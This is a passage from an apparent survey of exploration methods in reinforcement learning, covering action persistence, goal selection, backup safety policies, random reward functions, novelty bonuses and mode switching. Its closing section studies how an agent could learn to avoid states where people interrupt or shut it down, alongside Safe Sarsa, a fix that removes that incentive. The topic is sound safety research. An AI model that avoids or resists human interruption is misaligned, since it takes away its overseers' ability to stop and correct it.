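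Dabney and colleagues ran tests on 57 Atari games, which also included a version of R2D2 with bootstrapped heads. Their results suggest that persistence accounts for much of the benefit. Besides median scores, they measured the average shortfall from human performance, counting the shortfall as zero in games where the agent matched or exceeded human level.

| Agent | Median score (human = 1) | Average shortfall |
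|---|---|---|
| Plain R2D2 | 16.4 | 0.102 |
| With bootstrapped heads | 16.6 | 0.096 |
| With repeated random actions | 17.8 | 0.077 |

Repeating an arbitrary action did slightly better on both measures than acting on a guess. However, Atari games suit this method, since pushing the joystick left usually moves the player left. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a fixed rule for durations was ineffective in more complex tasks, especially those with a lot of physical contact. It worked better to choose the duration based on the novelty of the current state. Dabney and colleagues also warn that an agent may spend thousands of steps running into a wall. The Q-map agent's maze results show that it can turn corners, and it gives up on a destination that takes too long to reach.

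Persistence alone can also make a distant trap dangerous. In the earlier 21-cell corridor, an agent that has no goal but repeats random actions reaches the trap in about 8.5% of episodes, compared with 4.8% for an agent given a random destination and 0.1% for one making independent random moves. Repeating actions is the most dangerous of the three here because the agent often keeps going to the end of the corridor, while most destinations lie before it.

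A destination lets an agent steer. A competent agent can go around a hazard it knows about, but it can also follow a winding route to a hazard it would never reach by repeating any one action.

### Which destinations to choose

Apart from its bias towards the DQN's next move, the Q-map agent has no preference among destinations at the right distance. Much of the later work tries to choose goals that teach the agent more. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, compared uniform random goals with two alternatives. One favours places the agent has rarely visited and gives each a weight of

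1 / (p + 0.01)ⁿ

where p is the share of all steps that the agent has spent there. With n at 1, the agent picks an unvisited place 11 times as often as one where it has spent a tenth of its time. The other alternative replaces p with the difference between the agent's success rate for a goal and some target rate, so the agent practises goals of intermediate difficulty.

One test used a small grid with a cliff, where an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start. The goal-seeking agents ignored the task's rewards. Early in training, they avoided the cliff less well than a DQN agent that learned from those rewards, though they settled on the best route slightly sooner. Their weaker avoidance fits the way they learn, since a fall only delays them. Goals are also chosen uniformly from the 48 squares, ten of which are cliff, so about one goal in five is a cliff square.

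Selecting goals by success rate worked poorly on a slippery frozen lake, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. For some goals, the best achievable success rate was close to the target rate, so the agent kept practising them even after it could no longer improve at them.

Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, measures a goal's difficulty after the agent has had several episodes to adapt to it. A second agent searches for goals that are hard for the main agent, a network predicts how hard each one is, and the system picks at random from those in a middle range of difficulty. The main agent is never told its goal and must infer it from its rewards. In procedurally generated grid puzzles, this training improved exploration and adaptation to new tasks compared with other ways of choosing goals. The agent also fails many of its attempts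 by design, which would be a problem if failures caused damage.

Other recent work has the agent spend less time on substitute goals. The agent of Sotirchos and colleagues starts each episode by heading for the edge of known territory, but it may abandon that sub-goal and switch to the main task as soon as it comes across a state it has visited at most once.

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) used no substitute goals in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. Their agent collected all its data while pursuing the one difficult goal they cared about, such as putting a lid on a box with a robot arm. It did better than an agent whose goals ranged from easy to hard. In the three robot tasks, a random policy had no successes in 600,000 episodes, while this agent first succeeded after about 3,200 to 15,900 episodes, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues say they do not understand why the method works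 so well. Before it could do the task, the agent also punched the lid over and pushed a block far away, so having the right goal does not prevent strange behaviour while an agent is learning.

### Handing control to a safety policy

A destination's novelty and difficulty do not indicate whether it is dangerous. Designers can keep the same method of choosing goals and add a separate policy that takes over when the agent gets into trouble. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* tests this approach on two simulated machines that fail quickly if nobody controls them. One is a cart that must balance a pole while moving to assigned positions on a track, and the other is a drone that must fly to assigned points. The agent makes a mistake if the pole or drone tilts too far or the machine leaves its permitted area.

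The researchers train the safety policy first, in simulation and without any destinations. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in a set of calm states, such as those with the pole nearly upright and the cart almost still. If it needs T steps to reach this set and then stays there, its return is

G = γᵀ / (1 − γ)

They can therefore convert a predicted return into a recovery time:

T = log((1 − γ)G) / log γ

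With γ at 0.99, a predicted return of 50 means the safety policy needs about 69 steps to reach a calm state. The system makes 125 such predictions to describe the range of possible outcomes, and measures risk as the average of the worst 10%.

Recovery time alone can be misleading, because a neural network may classify a doomed state as recoverable if it resembles a safe one. The system therefore makes a second set of estimates of how close the machine will come to its limits. If the machine is likely to come too close, the system sets the risk to its maximum.

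The researchers then fix the safety policy and train a goal-conditioned policy from scratch. At each step, both policies propose an action. For the cart, the safety policy takes control when the estimated recovery time exceeds 70 steps, and gives it back when the estimate for the goal policy's proposed action is below 30. The gap between these thresholds prevents constant switching. At first the safety policy is in control most of the time, because the goal policy acts almost at random. The goal policy learns from all the steps, including those the safety policy chose, and gradually takes control more often.

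The protected agent made at most 27 mistakes in any of its twelve runs of 500,000 steps with the cart, and at most 7 in any of its nine runs of a million steps with the drone. It made none in some runs with each machine. A standard goal-conditioned agent made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98% of its goals with the cart, compared with 70% for the protected agent. The safety policy often stopped the cart from reaching goals near the ends of the track. The two agents had almost the same success rate with the drone.

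Stricter settings reduced the mistakes further. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, the cart made no mistakes in any run, but it reached very few goals. These counts exclude any mistakes made during the safety policy's own training, which took at least two million simulated steps.

All the cart's mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. Before a typical failure, the safety policy's estimates disagreed strongly with one another, a sign that it had little experience of the situation. The goal policy tends to cause this problem by taking the machine to states that the safety policy rarely visited in its own training. The researchers suggest using the disagreement to trigger an earlier switch. Results also depended heavily on which safety policy was used. One had no mistakes in three runs, while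 another had more than 25 in its worst run.

Two later methods also let a second policy intervene. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy alongside the task policy, which avoids a separate training phase but assumes the backup can keep the agent acceptably safe from every starting state. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery policy trained in advance for simulated walking robots. It claims to reduce falls but not eliminate them, and in one test, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as training without a recovery policy.

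A safety policy that can keep a robot balanced may still be unable to tell which places are dangerous. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a robot maps danger as it explores. It enters a new place only if the place is safe with high confidence, it has a safe way back, and an unlucky movement on the way would not take it anywhere unsafe. In 80 simulated trials where each move went as intended only 35% of the time, the robot always reached its goal without entering an unsafe area. A method that ignored this randomness in its planning succeeded in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe area in the rest. The robot needs a safe area to start from and sensors that measure danger. The danger must also increase gradually as the robot approaches a hazard, because otherwise nearby readings would not warn it about a sudden drop.

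## Random reward functions as exploration goals

A random reward function gives each state its own reward, whereas a destination rewards the agent only for reaching one place. A random reward function can therefore give an agent an arbitrary goal even where nobody has defined a map of places to go. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) built an exploration method on this idea. The agent receives a new random reward function for each trajectory, a stretch of experience that it later learns from, and is told which one it has.

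### One random vector per trajectory

The method describes every state s by a list of numbers called features, φ(s). At the start of a trajectory it draws a random vector z of the same length. The agent's extra reward in state s is then

F(s, z) = φ(s) · z = φ₁(s)z₁ + φ₂(s)z₂ + …

so z determines how much each feature is worth for the time being.

Two features are enough to show the effect. Take the nine-by-nine room again, but let each episode run for a fixed number of steps. The first feature is the agent's horizontal position, from −1 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall. The second is its vertical position, from −1 at the top to 1 at the bottom. Two possible draws of z give these rewards in the corners:

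| Corner | Features | F with z = (0.8, 0.6) | F with z = (−0.96, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | 0.68 |
| Top right | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −1.24 |
| Bottom left | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 1.24 |
| Bottom right | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.68 |

An agent that maximises F goes to the bottom right corner under the first draw and the bottom left under the second, and stays there. F rises with every step in the right direction, so the agent gets feedback on the way, whereas an agent sent to a destination usually gets no reward until it arrives.

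With these two features, the best square is practically always a corner, so no randomly drawn reward function sends the agent to the middle of the room. Features computed by a neural network can make other squares the best, but in general random reward functions still favour some behaviours over others.

Both the policy and the value function take z as an input, so the network can learn what to do for each draw, much as a goal-conditioned policy learns what to do for each goal. Without this input, the extra reward would be nearly useless here. If z and −z are equally likely, F averages to zero in every state, and the network could not distinguish the reward from noise.

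The random function does not replace the task's reward. The agent maximises the sum

r + λF(s, z)

where r is the task reward and λ is a weight. To see what this means for safety, put a pit in the bottom right corner, with a penalty of 1 for every step the agent spends there. Under the first draw, the corner now gives 1.4λ − 1, while the square above it gives 1.25λ. An agent that knows about the pit will stop next to it as long as λ is below about 6.7. If there is no task reward at all, it will walk into the pit whatever the weight. So will an agent that has not yet discovered the penalty.

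### Where the random rewards took the agent

Mahankali and colleagues compare how much an agent's trajectories vary within a single training iteration, the period between two policy updates. Action noise produces trajectories that resemble one another. Noise in the network's parameters makes them slightly more diverse. A novelty bonus produces diverse experience only over many iterations, presumably because the agent pursues much the same bonus in every trajectory of an iteration. Random Latent Exploration produces diverse trajectories within one iteration because each trajectory has its own z.

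Keeping one draw for a whole trajectory matters for the same reason that it did in bootstrapped DQN. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) describes how an untrained policy that stays fixed carries the agent along a "ballistic" path, while a policy redrawn at each step makes it diffuse. Ballistic distance grows in proportion to the number of steps and diffusive distance in proportion to its square root, so after 100 steps the agent is roughly 100 units from its start in the first case and 10 in the second.

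In one test, the agent explored four connected rooms, 50 by 50 cells in all, for 2.5 million steps. There was no task reward, so the random functions were a substitute objective in the strict sense. The method covered the rooms better than competing methods. But the agent had a generous budget of about 1,000 steps per cell, so the test is better evidence of how widely it explores than of how quickly.

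In larger tests that kept the task reward, Random Latent Exploration did better on average than either noise or novelty bonuses across 57 Atari games and nine robot-control tasks in the simulator Isaac Gym. The comparisons included ordinary action noise, NoisyNet (which adds noise to the network's parameters) and random network distillation, or RND, which rewards the agent for reaching states where a trained network still predicts poorly. Noise and novelty bonuses performed about equally well on average, so the added complexity of the bonuses brought little benefit across the whole set of games. However, an average can hide large losses on particular games, and related experiments with random rewards show how large those losses can be.

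### Are novelty bonuses random rewards in disguise?

Those experiments come from *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, by three of the same researchers, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal. They began by doubting both parts of the usual explanation for RND's success, that it measures novelty and that the agent learns to seek novelty out.

A good measure of novelty should fall, or at least not rise, as an agent gains experience of a place. But in a small grid world, the RND reward in one corner was zero after ten episodes and the highest in the whole grid after twenty. A larger prediction network did not fix this. The agent was also bad at collecting the reward. After 20 episodes of training on the RND reward alone, it collected 0.62, while a policy that moved at random collected 21.5. The random policy collected more in 19 of 24 comparisons, which covered four settings of how random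 the trained agent's own actions were and six points in training for each. The reward kept changing, so the agent was always learning to collect an earlier version of it.

If RND neither measures novelty well nor makes the agent pursue it well, perhaps it helps by disturbing the reward in a way that depends on the state. To test this, the researchers built rewards that measure nothing. A neural network with random weights assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, and the agent's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

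γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They call this a random potential function, and draw a new final layer for the network every five training iterations. The form comes from a 1999 result about reward shaping. If Φ stays fixed, the discounted extra rewards along a path cancel in pairs, and the total over T steps is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, the first term vanishes. The rest depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. It can still change what the agent tries while learning, which is all the researchers wanted it to do.

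This was tested with five runs on each of 13 Atari games in which RND clearly beats PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm. Scores are scaled so that PPO without an extra reward gets 0 and RND gets 1. The overall score leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Extra reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Random potential function, redrawn | 0.73 |
| Random potential function, never redrawn | 0.37 |
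| Random function of the next state, redrawn | 0.40 |
| Random function of the next state, never redrawn | 0.45 |
| Normal noise unrelated to the state | −0.15 |

Rewards that carry no information about novelty recovered over 70% of RND's advantage and beat RND on seven of the 13 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the random potential functions scored 546 against 2,496 for RND, though PPO alone scored practically nothing. The researchers think that a reward that keeps changing and never fades stops the agent from remembering promising areas. In Road Runner, the random rewards lowered the score from 46,687 to 36,377.

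In eight games where RND does worse than plain PPO, the random potential functions did slightly better than RND but still fell short of PPO in seven. In Elevator Action, they cut the agent's score by more than half. Random rewards seem to provide most of RND's benefit, but they also seem to share its drawback, at least in games where an agent can find the points without much exploration.

This is decent evidence that a bonus does not have to measure novelty to be useful. It is weaker evidence about how RND works, because two methods can reach similar scores for different reasons. The researchers also tuned their random rewards on Venture, one of the 13 games, and these rewards scored far below RND in Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known test of exploration. RND may therefore benefit from rewarding novelty, even if it measures novelty poorly.

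An agent with random potential functions isn't told which function is in force, and the function changes before the policy has had time to maximise it. The functions affect its behaviour, but it never becomes skilled at pursuing any of them. In Random Latent Exploration, the policy takes z as an input, so it can practise the whole family of functions throughout training. The 2016 warning concerned agents that coherently pursue a bad policy, so it applies much more to Random Latent Exploration than to agents with random potential functions, even where their scores are similar.

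### Fresh noise on every reward

The bottom row of that table is at odds with a later method. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add noise that has nothing to do with the state, and report that it helps a great deal. Each reward becomes

r + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The agent gets a new ε at every step. The standard deviation σ starts at 1 and declines linearly to zero, by default over the first 30% of training. After that, the agent receives only the true reward.

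Noise of this sort gives the agent no goal. It doesn't favour any state over another, and on average it leaves the value of every policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues argue that it works through the errors it causes in learning. When the agent fits its value estimates to noisy targets, one training step moves the network's parameters by an additional random amount, proportional to the noise and to the learning rate α. To a first approximation, this leaves the average output unchanged but increases the variance of the outputs by an amount proportional to

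α²σ²

The paper then argues that more varied value estimates produce more varied policies, which produce more varied trajectories. It states this as a theorem for DQN and another standard algorithm, with a strict inequality, meaning that the noisy agent's trajectories always vary more.

The first step is plausible, but the later ones don't follow. For example, adding 5 to the value of every action in one state can make the estimates more varied without changing what the agent does there. Two deterministic rules that start from the same state will each repeat a single trajectory, however much their outputs vary over the rest of the state space. Greater variance in the estimates may well lead to wider exploration in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

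The experiments are more persuasive. Ma and colleagues tested nine simulated robot tasks, each with a sparse reward that the agent gets only on success and with a dense one that reflects its progress. They added the noise to PPO and to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that already encourages varied actions. These are the average returns of the final agents on four of the sparse tasks:

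| Task | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Pick up a block | 11.0 | 48.5 | 0.4 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| Turn an egg in the hand | 0.6 | 74.2 | 0.9 | 79.3 | 0.1 |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 0.0 | 44.4 | 0.1 | 47.0 | 45.5 |

With noise alone, agents that had otherwise learned almost nothing performed about as well as RND or better, though they usually took longer to get there than agents using more structured methods. ExploRS, which combines a novelty bonus with a learned reward, had higher final returns than either noisy agent on all four of these tasks. With dense rewards, the improvement over the plain algorithms was mostly smaller, since the agent can already tell from the task's rewards whether it is getting closer to the goal.

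Ma and colleagues describe the method as robust to the amount of noise, which is true of most tasks but not all. When a robot had to slide a block to a target for a sparse reward, PPO's return was 5.0, 17.8 and 9.7 at initial variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They also concede that the method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or the task is extremely long, because the noise gives the agent no direction.

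### Why the two results differ

Mahankali and colleagues concluded from their Atari test that a useful random reward must depend at least on the next state. This conflicts with the robot results if it is taken as a general rule, but the two tests have little in common besides normal noise.

Doing well in the Atari games requires exploration, and some of them require a long series of correct moves before the first points. Even from what Ma and colleagues concede, one would expect poor results there. In the robot tasks, the plain agents seem to have settled early into doing very little. If every reward so far has been zero, an agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, and almost any disturbance might get it moving and bring the arm into contact with the block.

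The studies also differed in the size and timing of the noise. The Atari study put the game's rewards on a standard scale, multiplied its noise by 0.1, and left the noise on throughout training. The robot study began with noise as large as the reward for success, then removed it. Permanent noise can keep disturbing an agent that has already found a good policy, so some of the −0.15 may reflect a failure to settle at the end of training rather than exploration.

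Results also varied a lot from game to game, which that score doesn't show. By average score, the noisy Atari agents did better than plain PPO on about half of the 13 games and worse on about half. They even beat RND in Kangaroo and Tennis. The result is better evidence that the noise gave no overall gain on these games than that such noise never helps.

SAC stores each step's noise in its memory along with the step, and reuses the same draw, scaled down, whenever it replays that step. The estimates for rarely tried actions therefore vary most, as in the randomised value functions of Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, who redrew the noise to get a new guess for each episode. This might explain some of SAC's improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because PPO has no such memory and also improved.

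Nobody has compared the two methods by trying the strong, fading noise on the 13 Atari games and random functions of the state on the robot tasks. Until someone does, the most likely interpretation is that unstructured noise can free a stuck agent, but an agent that must travel a long way needs a reward that differs from place to place.

### Penalties under a random reward

All these studies measured scores or how widely the agent travelled, and none counted the harm agents did while exploring. An Atari agent that dies many times before reaching a high score still gets that score, and a simulated hand can drop the pen thousands of times without consequence.

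The closest thing to a measured downside comes from MountainCar, a classic problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach the top. Ma and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 at the top and a small penalty for using force everywhere else. Plain SAC learned to avoid the penalty by applying no force. With noise added to its rewards, it kept the car moving long enough to find the top. This persistence helped because the penalty was only a nuisance, but it would be a problem if the penalty marked real damage.

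Suppose that falling down a drop carries a penalty of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of falls will then seem neutral or even rewarding to the agent. The average over nine falls would mislead it only about once in 700 times, but the agent would have to fall nine times first. A penalty of 10 would be unmistakable from the first fall. Designers who use this method therefore need to make serious penalties large compared with the noise, which requires them to know in advance what the serious harms are.

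A random function of the state creates a different risk, because its errors don't average out within a trajectory. If z and −z are equally likely, any hazardous state has a positive value in half of all draws. How often the agent heads for it depends on the features. In the nine-by-nine room, if every direction of z is equally likely, each corner is the best square in a quarter of draws. If one corner held a pit, a competent agent with no task reward would therefore walk into it in a quarter of its trajectories, while an agent with a uniformly random destination would choose that square once in 81 times. A task reward that penalised the pit would protect an agent that had already learned about the penalty, provided the weight on the random function was small enough. An experiment could check this by counting how often an agent enters a penalised state with and without the random function,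 before and after it has learned about the penalty.

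## Switching between the task and a reward for novelty

An agent using Random Latent Exploration still earns the task's reward while it pursues a random one, so a penalty it has learned about can deter it. The Atari agent of Pîslar and colleagues has no such deterrent in its explore mode, where it ignores the game's score and pursues only novelty. It later goes back to pursuing the score. The safety of this temporary replacement depends on where the reward for novelty leads the agent and on what its policy for the task learns from periods when that policy was not in control.

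### How random network distillation measures novelty

The novelty reward comes from random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda, Edwards and colleagues' *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen image x into a list of numbers, f(x), with no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on the images the agent has seen and learns to reproduce the target's output. The novelty reward for an image is the predictor's squared error:

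‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error should be small in familiar places and large in new ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it grew.

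Earlier methods had the agent predict something useful, such as the next image, and rewarded it for wrong predictions. Because some events stay unpredictable forever, such an agent has an incentive to stand in front of a television showing static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues saw a version of it in Montezuma's Revenge, where their setup sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with the older kind of reward kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. RND avoids this problem by having the agent predict a meaningless function whose output depends only on the current image.

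When the reward included the game's score, RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, well above the human average, while PPO alone averaged 2,497. Agents that received only the novelty reward consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and found 21 in one run. They also scored points by collecting the keys they needed to enter new rooms.

### When to switch

Pîslar and colleagues' agent has two sets of Q-values, one for the score and one for the novelty reward. It takes the best action according to the first set in exploit mode and according to the second in explore mode. In other runs, the explore mode consisted of random actions. The researchers kept the modes fixed and studied when to switch between them, starting with how long the agent stays in explore mode:

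| Granularity | Time in explore mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Usually one action | Epsilon-greedy |
| Part of an episode | Several steps, but not the whole episode | The new agent |
| Episode | One whole episode | Practice games between tournament matches |
| Whole experiment | All of training | A novelty bonus that stays on throughout |

Exploring for part of an episode was the least studied of these, and it requires rules for starting and stopping. A blind rule ignores the agent's situation. For example, it may start exploration after every 100 steps, or with a probability of 0.01 at each step. An informed rule uses a signal that reflects the agent's uncertainty. Pîslar and colleagues chose the "value promise discrepancy", which measures how far recent events have departed from the agent's expectations. If V₀ is the return the agent expected k steps ago, r₁ to r_k are its rewards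 since then, and V_k is the return it expects now, the discrepancy is

D = |V₀ − (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k) − γᵏV_k|

(The paper's own formula discounts the rewards in the opposite order, which looks like a slip.) Suppose the agent expected 5 points, has since earned 1, and now expects 2 more. Without discounting, D is 2. An unexpected gain of 2 points would give the same D, since the formula takes the absolute value.

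The size of D varies a lot between games and over the course of training, so a fixed threshold would be impractical. The agent instead compares D with its own recent values. It subtracts the running average, divides by the running standard deviation, and exponentiates the result to get a positive number x⁺. It then switches with probability

min(1, ρ × x⁺ / average x⁺)

where ρ is the target rate of switching. If ρ is 0.01 and D is normally distributed, the agent switches about 0.6% of the time when D is at its average, and about 4.5% of the time when D is two standard deviations higher. Only relative surprise matters, so the agent keeps switching at about the target rate even when it can predict the game well.

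A bandit can tune the remaining settings. A bandit is a simple learning algorithm that repeatedly picks from a short list of options and comes to favour those that give better results. Before each episode, it may choose how long explore periods last (1, 10 or 100 steps) or the target rate (from 0.1 down to 0.0001), and it learns from that episode's score. The score therefore affects how much the agent explores, but not what it does in explore mode. If novelty-seeking near a hazard loses many points, the bandit can reduce exploration everywhere, but it cannot rule out exploration near that hazard in particular.

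### Results on seven Atari games

Pîslar and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games, five of which are known for hard exploration, with three runs per game. Averaged over the games, switching within episodes scored higher than switching at every step, switching only between episodes, or staying in either mode throughout. This held for both random exploration and novelty. But three runs is a small number, and the best version of the method differed from game to game.

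In Montezuma's Revenge, the best-performing version had to spend a large share of its time exploring, while high scores in other games usually required exploration on far fewer than half of all steps. Starting each episode in explore mode helped in some games and hurt in others. The informed trigger did better than regularly spaced switches in Frostbite and Gravitar when the agent explored for 10% of its steps under either method. But in a wider comparison of versions, Frostbite was the only game where an informed trigger clearly beat its blind equivalent.

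The scores come from a separate copy of the agent that always used exploit mode, so they don't show what happened to the agent while it explored. There is a hint in the results for Frostbite, a game where random actions can easily kill the player. Switching at random moments worked better there than switching at fixed intervals, possibly because some episodes then happened to include very little exploration.

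Pîslar and colleagues also point out that a switching agent may reach places that neither mode would reach alone. For example, the exploit mode may be able to cross a guarded bridge but have no reason to leave the path on the other side, while the novelty mode might leave the path but never get across the bridge. An agent that switches to the novelty mode after crossing can reach whatever lies off the path on the far side, so designers can't establish that it is safe by testing each mode separately.

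The informed trigger may add to this risk. D is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable, and a recent unexpected penalty makes the agent more likely to enter the mode in which penalties don't count.

### Later switching agents

Several later projects changed the switching rule. In *An Autonomous Non-monolithic Agent with Multi-mode Exploration based on Options Framework* (2023), Kim, Xuan and colleagues had the agent decide when to switch between several kinds of exploration. The maze agent in *Learning When to Switch* (2025) learns how much of the maze to cover, between 20% and 60%, before it heads for the goal. *Learning Actionable Information Landscapes for Multimodal Active Sensing in Hawkmoths* (2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds, so the agent explores until its uncertainty falls below the lower one and resumes only when it rises above the higher one. A blind switch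 is still useful for modelling animals. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026), which compares an agent with mice in a maze, the agent starts seeking the reward with a fixed probability at each step and must explore for seven steps after getting it.

Yang, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual roles in *KEA*. They argue that a novelty reward mostly draws an agent back to places it has seen only a few times, because the agent has no experience of places it has never seen. KEA therefore uses a novelty-seeking agent within known territory and switches to a second agent, which receives only the task's reward, where novelty is high. This second agent acts largely at random until it finds a reward, which helps it get past the edge of known territory by chance.

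In three simulated control tasks, adding KEA to RND raised the average return from 288 to 630, from 512 to 774, and from 790 to 875. Each task had only five runs, and the results varied widely. In the first task, the standard deviation for RND alone was 334, more than its average.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) also trains two policies, but only the exploration policy acts during training. The task policy learns off-policy from the results. The exploration policy maximises the estimated task value plus a bonus for uncertainty. This bonus keeps shrinking wherever the agent has been, so the policy's objective keeps changing. In a U-shaped maze without a task reward, a growing share of the network's neurons became inactive, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. Regularly moving the weights part of the way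 back to random values fixed this.

Researchers have also separated exploration from the task in language models. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, alternate between a task reward and an exploration reward during training. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses a model trained with a novelty bonus to produce training examples for a second model that never receives the bonus.

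### Why novelty can lead an agent to danger

Burda and colleagues observed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar. The researchers suggest that this might be because dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them.

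This agent received the score as well as the novelty reward, so it was not in a pure novelty mode. But it turned to the skull when no more points were within reach, so novelty was then its main incentive. Burda and colleagues also plotted the novelty reward over one episode and labelled many of its peaks. Eight of the labelled peaks came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four when it lost a life.

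The evidence for their explanation is thin. They do not report how often the agent played with dangerous objects or how often this killed it. A moving skull also produces many slightly different images, which might keep the prediction error high for reasons unrelated to danger. RND is also only a rough measure of novelty, as the experiments with random rewards showed.

This behaviour can be expected more generally, though, because a competent agent avoids pits, which keeps them novel. A random destination has no such connection with danger. Suppose a room has one pit and the novelty reward for a square is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, a formula that some earlier methods used. If the agent has visited every safe square 10,000 times and has fallen into the pit once, the reward is 0.01 for each safe square and 1 for the pit, so an agent in novelty mode will head straight for the pit.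 After 100 falls, the pit's reward is still 0.1, ten times that of any other square.

The better the task policy is at avoiding the pit, the longer the pit stays novel. In a game, the agent can fall in repeatedly until the novelty wears off. If the harm is irreversible, the first few visits can cause it before that happens.

How much risk an agent takes also depends on how its designers treat the end of an episode. If the novelty return stopped when the player died, the agent would lose the reward for anything new it might have found later in the episode. Burda and colleagues thought this could make an agent too cautious to try a difficult jump towards a secret room. They therefore let the novelty return continue past "game over" into the next episode, so an agent that died lost only the time it took to replay the familiar opening. Agents trained on novelty alone explored more rooms with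 this change. The change makes sense in a game, which restarts after the player dies, but a robot trained this way would underestimate the loss from its own destruction, because no new episode would follow.

Other exploration rewards don't necessarily have this drawback. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares novelty with empowerment, a reward for being able to influence what happens next, and links empowerment to "safety first" behaviour. A trapped agent has little influence, so this reward discourages agents from entering traps.

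Another option is to keep the task reward and limit the novelty reward. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, does this for a robot policy, noting that the robot might otherwise drop an object or leave its workspace because doing so is new. Yardımcı sets the weight on novelty so that an average episode yields a novelty return of one tenth of the reward for completing a task. But when Yardımcı replayed stored episodes with poorly initialised novelty statistics, the projected novelty return was 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for completing a task.

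This limit protects tasks the robot can already do, because the robot would lose reward by giving up a success for novelty. On a task it has never completed, it has no success to lose, so even a small novelty reward may determine what it does. The method is meant to help with these same tasks, but a first pair of training runs, one with the novelty reward and one without, showed no gain on them.

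### What the task policy learns from the switch

An agent that regularly loses control to a novelty mode might learn to avoid the situations in which this happens. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied the same problem for interruptions by people. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. If the robot learns that going out often ends without a reward, it may stay inside and sort boxes, although nobody wanted to change its priorities.

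Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. An agent that does the best it can under interruptions may fail this test, as a small example of theirs shows. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can stay in its first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to a second state, where it can earn 1 again. Without interruptions, the two plans are worth

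0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

so the agent should go to the second state. Now suppose that, half the time, an interruption in the second state forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Even if no interruptions followed that one, the plan of going there would be worth only

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

where the last term is the value of all later rewards. The agent now does better by staying in the first state forever, where nobody interrupts it.

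A Q-learning agent does not learn to do this, because its target uses the value of the best next action even if an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. The agent learns that the forced action earns nothing, but this doesn't lower its estimate of the value of going to the second state.

Sarsa, a standard on-policy algorithm, instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next:

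r + γQ(s′, a′)

If that action is often a forced one, the estimated value of going to the second state falls, and the agent learns to avoid that state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa draw a′ from the agent's own policy when it computes its target, even if an interruption forced a different action. They prove that both Q-learning and this version of Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, are safely interruptible.

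The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions can become almost certain over time, but only slowly enough that the agent can still explore. The environment must also have finitely many states, each reachable from every other. This rules out states the agent cannot leave, so the theorems do not cover an interruption that destroys the robot.

A switch to novelty-seeking can count as an interruption in this framework, because the definition allows any replacement policy. A Q-learning agent should therefore not learn to avoid places where it tends to switch to novelty-seeking. But practical agents often use modified forms of Q-learning, for which this guarantee may not hold.

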